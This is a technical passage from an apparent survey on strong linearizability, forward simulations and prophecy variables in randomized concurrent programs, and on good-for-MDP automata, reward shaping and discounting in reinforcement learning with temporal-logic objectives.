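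An atomic stack meets the requirement. A pop that comes before the push of 2 gets its value before the third thread reads the secret. A pop that comes after the push can return only 2 or the element directly beneath it, so the scheduler cannot make the returned value match both possible secrets.

Attiya and Enea then use a linearizable stack by Afek and colleagues, which consists of an array and a counter of the positions in use. A pop reads the counter, goes back through the array from there, and takes the first element it finds. The scheduler proceeds as follows:

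1. It lets the first thread push 0, and then the second thread push 1.
2. It lets both pops read the counter, then pauses them. From now on they will look only at the positions that hold 0 and 1.
3. It lets the third thread push 2 and read the secret.
4. If the secret is 1, it resumes the first thread's pop, which takes 1. If the secret is 0, it resumes the second thread's pop, which takes 1 and leaves 0 for the first thread.

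So *low1* always equals the secret. An atomic stack could produce each run on its own, because both pops could have come before the push of 2, in either order. But a scheduler for the atomic stack has to choose that order before the third thread reads the secret.

### Matching every scheduler

Attiya and Enea define *strong observational refinement*, a relation stricter than ordinary implementation that compares schedulers instead of sets of traces. For every program and every scheduler of that program with the concrete object, some scheduler of the same program with the abstract object must produce exactly the same set of program traces. These schedulers determine the object's steps but not the program's own choices, such as coin tosses.

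If this relation holds, every hyperproperty that the program has with the abstract object also holds with the concrete one. This includes requirements on probabilities, because we can write the probability of each program step into its name.

Attiya and Enea prove that strong observational refinement holds exactly when there is a forward simulation, a matching built from the start of the run onwards. The proof that a forward simulation implies refinement is simple, because the abstract scheduler can copy the concrete one. Whenever the concrete object takes a step, the simulation immediately supplies matching abstract steps.

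The other direction is proved by constructing a program that announces, before each step of the object, which continuations will be possible after it. An abstract scheduler that produces the same announcements has to keep the same continuations possible at every step, which gives a forward simulation. A forward simulation amounts to a history variable and a refinement mapping, so a proof that needs only those preserves probabilities, at least over finite runs, while a proof that also needs prophecy is not guaranteed to.

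Golab and colleagues had already found the corresponding condition for atomic objects, which they call *strong linearizability*. For ordinary linearizability, we can look at the whole run before we choose an order for its operations. Strong linearizability requires a rule that assigns an order to every finite beginning of a run and, as the run continues, only adds operations to the end of that order. In the language of the last section, we must be able to choose the order causally.

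The three-bit register fails this test. When the first write is complete and the reader is paused, the order must already contain that write. If the rule has put the read before the write, the order is wrong when the coin chooses 0, and otherwise it is wrong when the coin chooses 2.

Golab and colleagues proved that if objects are strongly linearizable, a scheduler that sees every coin toss immediately has no more power than it has with atomic objects. They also proved that, in general, no weaker condition guarantees this. Attiya and Enea showed that an object is strongly linearizable exactly when it has a forward simulation to the atomic object. Golab and colleagues proved that no comparably general condition exists for a weaker scheduler, which cannot intervene between a process's coin toss and its next operation on a shared object.

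### Runs that never finish

Attiya and Enea's equivalence covers only finite traces. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) found that a forward simulation is not enough when traces can be infinite. Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim then worked out the exact condition in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement* (2022).

One counterexample is a shared counter to which two threads each add 1. A thread reads the counter, tries to store the new value, and starts again if the attempt fails. An attempt fails even if the other thread has only read the counter in the meantime. A scheduler can therefore alternate the two threads so that both fail forever. With an atomic counter, both additions finish under every scheduler, because a scheduler must always choose some available step.

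A forward simulation to the atomic counter still exists, because the atomic counter can match each failed attempt by doing nothing. If the program earned a reward for completing an addition, this scheduler could keep the reward at 0, whereas the program would always earn it with the atomic counter.

Derrick and colleagues repaired the condition by requiring the concrete state to move down in an ordering with no infinite descent whenever the abstract object does nothing. This *progressive* forward simulation is sufficient for strong observational refinement, but Dongol and colleagues showed that it is not necessary, because the abstract object may itself be able to take internal steps forever. Their *weak progressive* version drops the requirement in that case and is equivalent to strong observational refinement on finite and infinite traces.

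Plain forward simulation is still enough if the concrete object cannot take internal steps forever. Every *lock-free* object meets this condition, because some operation always eventually finishes. The faulty counter also passes the new test against a more permissive specification, in which an addition can back off any number of times.

### A hierarchy of objects

We can also use forward simulations to compare two implementations. In *A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) place one linearizable object below another if the higher one can simulate it, and treat objects that simulate each other as equal. They prove that the objects for any one specification then form a *lattice*, meaning that any two have a least object above both and a greatest object below both.

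The lowest object in the lattice never returns from any operation. The highest stores the whole history together with one possible order of the operations, which it can rearrange whenever an operation takes effect, as long as the results already assigned stay the same. An object is linearizable exactly when this highest object can simulate it. So every linearizable object has a forward simulation, but what the simulation guarantees about probabilities depends on its target. The highest object leaves the scheduler so much freedom that a simulation to it guarantees nothing beyond linearizability.

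If we require operations to finish, the lowest object is instead Herlihy's well-known general construction. Wang and colleagues do not know whether every two objects then still have a greatest object below both.

They also proved, and checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that Herlihy and Wing's queue is strictly below the *time-stamped queue*, which marks each element with its insertion time. They found a run of the time-stamped queue with two possible continuations that no single state of Herlihy and Wing's queue can match. By Attiya and Enea's theorem, any guarantee about the probabilities of a program's finite runs that holds with the time-stamped queue also holds with Herlihy and Wing's queue, but the reverse is not true in general.

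### What this means for expected reward

Expected reward depends on a distribution over traces. A proof that relies on prophecy shows that the specification permits each trace of the implementation. It does not rule out that an adaptive scheduler, or an environment that reacts to events, can force a distribution that it could not force under the specification. This is an inference from the theorems above, which are not about rewards. In the three-bit register example, if the reward is the value the reader reads, the lowest expected reward that a scheduler can force falls from 1 to 1/2.

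If a proof uses prophecy but a forward simulation also exists, the probabilities still carry over, although that proof does not show it. If no forward simulation exists, the theorem implies that some program and scheduler reveal a difference, but a particular program may be unaffected.

Lamport and Merz's proof for the snapshot algorithm has two stages. The first goes from the algorithm to the specification that postpones the choice of the returned value, and needs no prophecy. The second goes from that specification to the atomic one and needs prophecy, so the probabilities can change at this stage. Attiya and Enea prove a result similar to the first stage for a simplified snapshot algorithm, and recommend using a specification that postpones the choice to reason about randomized programs.

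### When the probabilities are safe

A bound that holds on every trace carries over from the specification to the implementation. If the visible trace determines the reward, and every trace that the specification permits earns at least 5, then every run of the implementation earns at least 5, and so the average is at least 5. For the three-bit register, this argument shows that the average is between 0 and 2, but not that it is at least 1.

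Strongly linearizable objects are also safe, apart from the problem of runs that never finish. We can build any kind of strongly linearizable object with *compare-and-swap*, an instruction that changes a memory cell only if the cell still holds an expected value. Simpler instructions are often not enough, and *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya, 2025) shows this for queues. Suppose three processes each add an element and a fourth then removes one. Once any addition is complete, the first element in the order is fixed, and so is the result of the removal. The three processes must therefore have agreed on whose element comes first. For four or more processes, reads, writes, swaps and similar instructions cannot do this in a lock-free queue.

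The timing of the random choice matters too. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (Lahav and Shoham, 2024) describes a register whose read loads the stored value twice and returns either result. One thread writes 1, writes 2 and tosses a coin that shows 1 or 2, while another thread reads. The scheduler can make one load get 1 and the other get 2, then, after the toss, choose which of them the read returns. The read then matches the coin with probability 1, compared with 1/2 for an atomic register.

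In another program, the threads write 1 and 2, wait for each other, and only then toss the coin and read. The probability of a match is then 1/2 for all four registers in the comparison, but with some other linearizable registers the scheduler can still change it.

If a program cannot avoid tossing coins during operations, we can still limit how much a scheduler can exploit the tosses. *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021) studies the ABD register, which simulates shared memory through messages. Each operation begins by querying for the latest value, and its place in the order is fixed when the query ends. A scheduler can therefore exploit a coin toss only if it happens during a query.

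Their example program has three processes and one coin toss. With atomic registers it terminates with probability at least 1/2, but with ABD registers a scheduler can make it run forever. Their remedy is to make each operation repeat its query *k* times and use one of the results at random. The scheduler can make only one of those results depend on the toss. For *n* processes and at most *r* random steps, with *k* at least *r*, they prove that

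P(bad outcome) ≤ A + [1 − ((*k* − *r*)/*k*)ⁿ⁻¹] × (B − A),

where A and B are the highest probabilities of the bad outcome that a scheduler can force with atomic registers and with the original ones. In the example, *n* = 3, *r* = 1, A is at most 1/2 and B is 1. Two queries per operation bring the bound down to 7/8, so the program terminates with probability at least 1/8. With ten queries, it terminates with probability at least 0.405.

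## Adding a prophecy variable to a Markov decision process

In a set of traces, a wrong prediction does no harm, because every visible trace also occurs with the right predictions. A Markov decision process (MDP) also gives each run a probability, so if we add a prediction to its state, we have to say what sets the prediction and what happens to the probability of runs where it is wrong.

Suppose the order desk receives one order at a time, and each customer independently pays with probability 0.7 and cancels with probability 0.3. We add a variable p that predicts, when the order arrives, whether the customer will pay. Under Lamport and Merz's rules, the customer can pay only if p is *paid* and cancel only if p is *cancelled*. The value of p could be drawn at random, taken from the actual future, or chosen by the agent.

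### If chance sets the prediction

Let p be *paid* with probability 0.7, independently of what the customer will do.

| Prediction | Customer | Probability | Legal step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid | pays | 0.49 | yes |
| paid | cancels | 0.21 | no |
| cancelled | pays | 0.21 | no |
| cancelled | cancels | 0.09 | yes |

With probability 0.42, the run reaches a state where the customer's next step is not legal. The probabilities of the legal steps no longer add up to 1, so the result is not an MDP.

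Lamport and Merz let the liveness condition exclude runs with impossible predictions. In a Markov decision process, excluding those runs changes the probabilities of the rest. The legal runs have a total probability of 0.58, and the legal runs in which the customer pays have a probability of 0.49, so rescaling raises the probability of payment from 0.7 to about 0.84. If a fair coin sets p, the legal runs have probability 0.35 with payment and 0.15 without, and rescaling gives the correct 0.7. But each order then halves the total probability of the legal runs, so over an endless series of orders it is zero.

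### If the prediction is always true

Now let p always equal what the customer will actually do. No run gets stuck, but the transition probabilities are now conditional on p. The customer pays with probability 1 when p is *paid* and with probability 0 when p is *cancelled*. Unlike the equivalent MDPs that we built with history variables, this process does not keep the original probabilities in every enlarged state.

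If a payment earns 10 and a cancellation costs 4, accepting every order earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8 per order on average, ignoring the discount. An agent that sees p knows which orders customers will cancel, so it can decline them and earn 0.7 × 10 = 7. No policy in the real shop can earn 7, because the agent has to decide before the customer does.

A true prediction can also take options away from the agent. Suppose p predicts that the agent will accept the order and the customer will then cancel it. Whenever p is true, the agent can no longer decline, because declining would make the prediction false.

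We can avoid both problems by hiding p from the agent. The visible traces then keep their original probabilities, but p is only a label that we could equally well fill in afterwards.

### If the agent sets the prediction

The remaining option is to make the prediction an extra action of the agent. The customers behave as before, so the original transition probabilities stay the same. A run with a wrong prediction continues but no longer counts as a success.

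Automata theory has a standard construction for this, the *product* of an MDP with a nondeterministic automaton. Let T(s, a)(s′) be the probability that action *a* takes the MDP from state s to state s′. The automaton reads the labels of each state and may have several possible moves.

- A state of the product is a pair (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state.
- An action is a pair (a, q′). Here *a* is an action that the MDP offers in s, and q′ is a state that the automaton can move to from q when it reads the labels of s.
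- The action (a, q′) leads to (s′, q′) with probability T(s, a)(s′).
- A run of the product is *accepting* if its automaton part visits accepting states infinitely often, which is the Büchi condition from earlier.

With a deterministic automaton, only one q′ is possible at each step, so the agent makes no guesses and the automaton state is a history variable. With a nondeterministic automaton, the agent chooses q′ before seeing the rest of the trace, which determines whether the choice was right. In *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025), Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues describe unrestricted nondeterminism as "future forecasting capabilities" that neither the agent nor the environment has.

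We can now compare two probabilities:

- P_met is the highest probability, over all policies for the MDP, that the trace meets the requirement. This means that the automaton has *some* accepting sequence of moves on the trace.
- P_guess is the highest probability, over all policies for the product, that the sequence of moves *the agent chose* is accepting.

P_guess is never greater than P_met. Removing the guesses from any policy for the product leaves a policy for the original MDP, possibly with memory, that produces the same traces with the same probabilities. Whenever the agent's guessed run is accepting, the automaton has an accepting run on that trace, so the trace meets the requirement. A trace can also meet the requirement when the guessed run is not accepting, because the agent may have missed the accepting run.

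An automaton is *good for MDPs* if P_guess = P_met in every finite MDP. Every deterministic automaton has this property. A nondeterministic automaton has it only if the agent can make the guesses during the run without lowering the best achievable probability.

### Guesses that lose probability

The automaton of Hahn and colleagues that must guess each letter before reading it lacks this property. It accepts every sequence, so P_met = 1. But if the letters are independent and equally likely, every policy eventually guesses wrong with probability 1, so P_guess = 0.

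Better odds of guessing correctly do not solve the problem. Suppose the agent must guess whether each customer will pay. The best policy is always to guess *paid*, which is right for ten orders in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, and for all orders with probability 0. P_met is still 1, because every series of payments and cancellations has a correct series of guesses.

A single guess can also lower the probability of success if the agent has to make it too early. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an example in which the automaton accepts only two sequences: *a* followed by *a* forever, and *a* followed by *b* forever. The automaton has to choose between them when it reads the first letter. The process produces one of the two sequences with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Every possible trace meets the requirement, so P_met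 = 1, but the agent can do no better than guess the more likely sequence, so P_guess = 2/3.

An agent that maximizes P_guess may also choose the wrong actions. Suppose the automaton is the same as before and the agent starts with two options. After option X, the trace continues with *a* forever or with *b* forever, each with probability 1/2. After option Y, it continues with *a* forever with probability 0.6, and otherwise alternates between the letters. Option X always meets the requirement, but the agent's best guess after X succeeds only half the time. Option Y meets the requirement with probability 0.6, and the guess "*a* forever" succeeds with the same probability. The optimal policy for the product chooses Y because its outcome is easier to predict.

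*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) gives two automata for a requirement that every trace meets. In the same process, P_guess is 0 for the nondeterministic automaton and 1 for the deterministic one, so the wrong value comes from the automaton, not the requirement.

### Guesses that can wait

A Büchi automaton for the requirement "from some point on, *p* is always true" needs a guess, because no deterministic Büchi automaton can express that requirement. With the automaton described earlier, the agent has to guess when to jump to the accepting state, and the run fails if *p* is ever false after that. Unlike the guesses above, this one has no deadline, so the agent can wait until the guess is almost certainly right.

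Suppose the requirement is that from some point on, no customer cancels. Before each order, the shop has a 0.1 probability of switching permanently to payment in advance, after which nobody can cancel. Until then, each customer cancels with probability 0.3. The shop eventually switches with probability 1, so P_met = 1.

If the agent jumps at the very start, the guess is right with probability x, where x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × x, which gives x ≈ 0.27. If it can see when the shop switches, it can wait until then and be certain. Even if it sees only payments and cancellations, it can wait for a long series of payments:

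| Payments in a row before the jump | Probability that no cancellation follows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.9997 |

A series of any given length eventually occurs with probability 1, so the agent can make its chance of success arbitrarily close to 1.

This works in general. Under any fixed policy, the probability that *p* will stay true from now on, given what has happened so far, tends to 1 on almost every trace where *p* is eventually always true. An agent that jumps as soon as this probability reaches 1 − ε therefore succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε) times the policy's probability of meeting the requirement.

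In a finite MDP, the agent can do even better, because with probability 1 a run ends up in an *end-component*, a set of states and actions that the agent can keep visiting forever without leaving. Schewe and colleagues explain that the same states and choices then keep recurring, which gives the automaton unlimited chances to guess correctly. An agent that knows the MDP can jump once it is in an end-component where it can keep *p* true.

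A Büchi automaton is *limit-deterministic* if it has an initial part without accepting states and a deterministic accepting part that it never leaves. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a construction in which the initial part is deterministic too, and the only guess is the jump between the two parts. Such an automaton exists for every ω-regular requirement and is good for MDPs. Limit-determinism alone does not make an automaton good for MDPs. Schewe and colleagues' automaton for the two sequences is also limit-deterministic, but it has to jump at the first letter.

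A guess with a deadline is also safe if the agent can try again after a mistake. For example, Weinhuber and colleagues study the requirement that, infinitely often, *a* is true and *b* is true exactly *n* steps later. A deterministic automaton has to store at which of the last *n* steps *a* was true. Their automaton instead picks one occurrence of *a*, in effect predicting that *b* will be true *n* steps later, and counts the steps. If the prediction is wrong, it returns to its initial state and picks another. Predictions that are each right with probability 0.7 are enough, because with probability 1 infinitely many of them will be right. For *n* = 10, this automaton has 11 states, while the smallest one from the two general methods in their comparison has 514.

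### Guesses against an opponent

Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman proposed a stricter condition in 2006 for automata that face an opponent. Schewe and colleagues define it by a game between two players, Adam and Eve. In each round, Adam chooses a letter and Eve responds with a move of the automaton. Eve wins if her run is accepting or if the automaton does not accept Adam's sequence. The automaton is *good for games* if Eve has a winning strategy, which is a single causal rule that produces an accepting run on every sequence the automaton accepts.

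The waiting automaton for "from some point on, *p* is always true" fails this test. Adam keeps *p* true until Eve jumps, makes it false once, and then keeps it true forever. If Eve never jumps, he keeps *p* true throughout. In both cases the sequence meets the requirement, but Eve's run is not accepting. In an MDP, the agent faces what Hahn and colleagues call "blind nature", which cannot wait for the agent to jump before making *p* false.

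Every good-for-games automaton is good for MDPs, but not the reverse. Good-for-games Büchi automata can express only what deterministic Büchi automata can, so games often need a more complicated acceptance condition, such as parity. Automata that are good for MDPs can also be much smaller. Schewe and colleagues construct a family of them with *n* + 2 states for which the number of states in the smallest equivalent good-for-games Büchi automata grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2). Automata with unrestricted nondeterminism can be smaller still, and the same researchers give examples with *n* + 2 states for which every equivalent good-for-MDPs automaton has at least 2ⁿ states. They also show that an algorithm can decide whether a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs in at most exponential time.

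The difference between the two conditions matters when we do not know the transition probabilities exactly. In an *interval MDP*, each probability can take any value in a given range, and the analysis assumes that an adversary chooses the values. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval MDP *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a probability with a lower bound above 0. They show that good-for-MDPs automata are enough for stable interval MDPs, but that interval MDPs that are not stable need good-for-games automata.

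At the order desk, every endless series of orders contains infinitely many payments or infinitely many cancellations. Suppose an automaton must at some point commit to one of these, as in an example from Hahn and colleagues. If the probability of cancellation is always between 0.1 and 0.5, both occur infinitely often with probability 1, so either commitment succeeds. If the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the adversary can wait until the agent commits to payments and then make every customer cancel, so the guess fails even though the requirement still holds on every trace.

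### Learning which guess to make

The agent makes guesses because deterministic automata, which can track any ω-regular requirement without them, have acceptance conditions that are hard to turn into rewards. A 2014 proposal used deterministic *Rabin* automata, which accept a trace if it satisfies at least one of several conditions, and based the reward on one of these conditions.

The 2018 paper gives a counterexample with four cells in a square. The agent starts in one corner and can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to one neighbouring cell with probability *p* and to the other with probability 1 − *p*. It must eventually stay forever in one of these two cells and never enter the corner diagonally opposite the start.

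The best policy is to go once and then rest, which always succeeds. But if the designer rewards staying in only one of the two cells, the agent will leave the other one and risk entering the forbidden corner. For *p* = 1/2, the policy that maximizes this reward meets the requirement with probability 2/3, whichever cell the designer rewards. With a limit-deterministic automaton, the agent can first see where it has landed and then choose which condition to satisfy.

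To turn the Büchi condition into a reward, the paper adds a target state. Each accepting transition of the product leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and otherwise continues as before. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the target. A run that would contain infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, while a run with only five reaches it with probability 1 − ζ⁵, about 0.05 for ζ = 0.99. Hahn and colleagues prove that if ζ is close enough to 1, every policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the target also maximizes the probability of meeting the requirement. The agent needs no penalty for wrong guesses, since a failed guess leads to no more accepting transitions.

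They tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, without a model of the MDP. They used 21 small problems, with 3 to 122 MDP states and 1 to 25 automaton states. A model checker with full access to each MDP confirmed the probabilities the learner computed. The highest achievable probability was 1 in 19 problems, 0.823 in a small frozen-lake problem and 0.5 in the remaining one.

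Another experiment compared values of ζ. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all along it but ends in a part of the MDP with none. The second has none until it reaches a part where they recur forever. The learner had 20,000 episodes of 80 steps for each value of ζ. When ζ was small, the learner rated the two chains equally, and its policy met the requirement only half the time. With a larger ζ, it chose the second chain. In theory the second chain is better for every ζ, but the difference can be too small for the learner to detect.

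Since ζ has to be close to 1, the reward tends to come late. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn, Perez and colleagues instead give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition and discount by ζ only there. They prove that the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the target divided by 1 − ζ, so the same policies are optimal. The paper reports no experiments.

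### Some automata are easier to learn with

Automata that are good for MDPs can differ in how easily an agent learns to use them. At first, the agent guesses at random, so it rarely receives a reward if most guesses make success impossible. In the paper that introduced good-for-MDPs automata, Hahn and colleagues identify three features that make learning easier: few options at each guess, few opportunities to guess too early, and the possibility of recovering from a wrong guess.

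They construct *slim* automata, which never offer more than two options, and compare them with the usual limit-deterministic ones. In each of the following tasks, they used the same learning algorithm settings for both kinds.

| Requirement | Limit-deterministic automaton | Slim automaton | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines five conditions of the form "from some point on, always pᵢ" | 7 states | 275 states | The agent learned the optimal policy only with the slim automaton |
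| "From some point on, the number of chocolates left is always odd" | 3 states | 4 states | The agent learned the optimal policy reliably only with the slim automaton |

In the chocolate task, the agent picks from five boxes of twelve chocolates, and the total changes between odd and even with every chocolate it takes. It can keep the total odd only by reaching for an empty box. The automaton with three states allows the jump whenever the total is odd, so an agent that is still exploring almost always jumps too soon. The slim automaton is larger, but it is easier to learn with because it allows the jump only after two odd totals in a row, when there is some evidence for the guess that the total will stay odd.

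The third feature, recovery, played a role in a test with a cart that has to balance a pole. The requirement was that the pole never fall, that the cart never leave the track, and that either *x* eventually stay true forever or *y* be true infinitely often. On the left two thirds of the track, *x* and *y* alternate. On the right third, *y* is always true, but to get there the cart has to cross a barrier that makes it fail with probability 1/3. The cart can therefore meet the requirement by staying on the left, where *y* keeps recurring. The agent trained with a limit-deterministic automaton of 4 states, a slim one of 8 states, and a hand-made one of 4 states that let the agent correct wrong guesses. The learning curves differed between the automata, but each curve averaged only three runs, and the paper gives no general method for constructing automata that allow such corrections.

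Hahn and colleagues also checked how often ordinary tools produce a suitable automaton without any special construction. Of 1,000 random LTL formulas, 315 gave deterministic Büchi automata, and they showed that another 115 automata were good for MDPs. For the other 570, they found no proof or their tests ran out of time, so some of these automata may also be suitable.

### Current uses

An automaton can make some guesses at random. Weinhuber and colleagues use *0/1-probabilistic* automata, which choose their moves at random and accept every sequence with probability either 0 or 1. When such an automaton has several possible moves, the states they lead to accept exactly the same continuations, so no single choice can cause a sequence to be wrongly rejected. The random predictions for the order desk lacked this property. Their method starts from a good-for-MDPs automaton, leaves its original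 guesses to the agent, and merges states in a way that adds only random choices with this property. For one requirement on message acknowledgements, it reduced the automaton from 261 states to 21.

In many tasks an agent learns in one continuous run and cannot start again after a wrong guess. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, let the agent return the automaton to its initial state for a small penalty, while the environment continues undisturbed. This suits requirements that stay satisfied when any finite sequence of events is added before the trace, so the agent can always recover from a wrong guess. Their reward machine is nondeterministic, and the agent maximizes its average reward per step.

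They compared this with two earlier methods, including the one from 2018, in runs without environment resets. For each method and problem, they tried 200 random combinations of settings with 10 million training steps each. On many problems, the earlier methods failed with every combination, while the new method always reached an optimal policy with some of them. The earlier methods also worked when they could reset the environment. In that case, the new method was faster than both on 3 of 10 problems. On the largest problem, it took 6.1 seconds, while the earlier methods took 3.9 and 2.3 seconds.

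Other recent work gives the guess to the agent in the same way. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which covers requirements that involve timing, the learner resolves the automaton's choices through additional actions. Limit-deterministic automata are also common in work on agents that follow many different instructions, such as *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026). One instruction in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) is to reach red at some point or to stay on green forever from some point on, and only the green part needs a guess. *PlatoLTL* (2026) removes the jumps that need no guess, which makes the automaton smaller and the agent's instructions simpler. For example, it removes the jump for "eventually *b*", because the agent can wait until *b* is true.

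## Paying the reward after the future has settled the label

In the last section, the agent guessed the label and earned a reward only if the guess was correct. A designer can also build the reward from the label itself. No device can determine the label's value at step t, so the designer has to either wait until the trace settles it or give an estimated reward immediately.

### Waiting

Suppose we want to reward the agent at step *t* if *p* is true at *t* and *q* is true *k* steps later. This requirement is reward-unstable because the reward comes before the event it depends on. We can instead give the same reward at step *t* + *k* if *q* is true then and *p* was true *k* steps earlier. Adding a history variable that stores the last *k* values of *p* gives an equivalent MDP of the kind that Thiébaux and colleagues define.

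The rewriting changes the reward's discounted value, because a discounted total multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. A fixed delay shrinks all the delayed rewards by the same factor, which matters only if the agent also earns other rewards that arrive on time. A variable delay matters more because it shrinks the delayed rewards by different factors.

At the order desk, let a payment earn +1 and a cancellation −1, at the step when the customer pays or cancels. With γ = 0.9, these rewards have the following values at the moment the agent accepts the order:

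| Steps until the customer pays or cancels | Payment | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 50 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

An agent that controls the timing can therefore gain by delaying cancellations. If it makes customers fill in a form that takes nine steps to process, the penalty for each cancellation falls from 0.90 to 0.35, without preventing any cancellations. The delay also changes which orders the agent accepts. If payments arrive after one step and cancellations after ten, an order has a positive expected value whenever the customer pays with probability above 0.28, so the agent gains on average even from orders that customers cancel seven times out of ten.

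Discounting distorts any reward for something that should happen eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that a discounted learner assigns value γᵏ to a run that first reaches its target at step *k*, even if the designer only cares whether the run gets there. With γ = 0.9, a policy that reaches the target after one step half the time earns 0.45, and a policy that always reaches it after ten steps earns 0.35. A discount closer to 1 would fix this example, but the paper cites a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues that no translation into discounted rewards preserves the optimal policies in general.

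### Undoing the discount

If a history variable records the step *t* at which the agent accepted each order, we can multiply a reward that arrives *k* steps later by 1/γᵏ. Its weight at step 0 is then γᵗ⁺ᵏ × 1/γᵏ = γᵗ, the same as if it had arrived at step *t*. Each cancellation therefore subtracts exactly 1 from the return measured from the step of acceptance, and the agent gains nothing from delay.

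The correction has limits. A cancellation after 10 steps now brings a penalty of 2.87, and one after 100 steps brings a penalty of about 37,600. An agent that learns from samples will get very erratic estimates if a few rare events bring penalties that large. The agent also avoids the penalty, however large the multiplier, if it can postpone the cancellation forever or past the last step of a training run.

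A deadline solves these problems. If customers have to pay or cancel within 30 steps, and every run continues until the last order is settled, the multiplier never exceeds 24.

Another option is to drop the discount and maximize the average reward per step. In an endless series of orders, delaying every penalty by at most ten steps does not change the long-run average. Kazemi and colleagues prefer averages to discounts for tasks without a natural end. They point out that a discount close to 1 makes learning slow and possibly unstable, and that the required discount depends on transition probabilities the learner does not know.

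### Paying an estimate now

Instead of waiting, we can pay the label's expected value given the trace so far. Let Lₜ be the value of the label at step t, here +1 or −1, and let

vₜ = E[Lₜ | the trace up to t].

For a fixed policy, vₜ is causal, and paying it instead of Lₜ leaves the expected total unchanged. By the law of total expectation, vₜ and Lₜ have the same average over all traces, so

E[Σ γᵗvₜ] = Σ γᵗE[vₜ] = Σ γᵗE[Lₜ] = E[Σ γᵗLₜ].

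Suppose a quarter of the orders come from customers who have cancelled before. These customers cancel 60% of the time and the others 20%. The estimates are −0.2 and 0.6, and their average is 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.4. Overall, 30% of orders are cancelled, so the average label is also 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The reward for any single order is wrong, but the errors average to zero and the agent has no delay to exploit.

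The equation holds for one policy at a time. If the agent influences the event, vₜ depends on the policy. Suppose that after accepting an order the agent can ship on time, which costs 0.1, or ship late for nothing. Customers cancel 30% of orders that ship on time and 80% of those that ship late. Ignoring the discount, the true values are:

| Policy | Expected label | Shipping cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
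| Accept and ship on time | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Accept and ship late | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who watches an agent that ships on time will estimate 0.4 and give that reward for each acceptance. The agent then gets 0.4 however it ships, so it learns to ship late. If the designer notices and lowers the estimate to −0.6, the agent learns to decline every order. The agent has no reason to ship on time in either round, because it receives its reward before it ships anything.

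This problem does not arise if the label's probability, given the trace so far, is the same under every policy, as when customers decide independently of everything the agent does after accepting. The same vₜ then works for all policies, and the best policy does not change.

Otherwise we can correct the reward once the customer decides. The agent gets 0.4 at acceptance, then a further 0.6 if the customer pays or −1.4 if the customer cancels. We multiply this second reward by 1/γᵏ to cancel the discounting, so the two add up to the true label and the agent again has a reason to ship on time. But the reward now depends on waiting for the customer's decision, with the limits described above.

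### Labels that never settle

Waiting does not work for a label like "always *p* from now on". The label becomes false at the first step where *p* fails, but no finite trace can show that it is true, so a reward for its truth would never arrive. We could give a penalty at the first failure instead, but discounting would make the penalty for a late failure small. The remaining option is to look for the policy most likely to meet the requirement, without turning the requirement into a discounted reward.

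For this task, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) determines which requirements allow a guarantee after finitely many samples. The standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

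They prove that an LTL requirement is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*. This means there is a fixed horizon H such that any two traces that agree on their first H steps either both meet the requirement or both violate it. "The customer cancels within 30 steps" is finitary, but "the customer eventually cancels" and "always *p*" are not.

A small example shows why. An agent in state *g* has two actions. One leads to state *h* with probability *x*, the other leads to state *q* with probability *x*, and both otherwise leave the agent in *g*. The agent does not know which action is which, and the requirement is never to reach *q*. Repeating the action that can lead to *h* forever meets the requirement with probability 1, and repeating the other forever meets it with probability 0.

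Until the agent has left *g* at least once, it can only guess. In *N* attempts, it leaves with probability at most 1 − (1 − *x*)ᴺ. Yang and colleagues derive from this that any PAC algorithm needs

*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *x*)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if *x* is 0.1, about 1,600 if *x* is 0.001, and 1.6 million if *x* is one in a million. The environment has the same few states and actions in every case, so no bound that depends only on their number can be enough.

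The argument extends to every requirement that is not finitary. For each one, a trace can repeat some loop of events any number of times and still continue in a way that reverses the verdict. By labelling the states to match, we can make the same pair of environments hard for that requirement.

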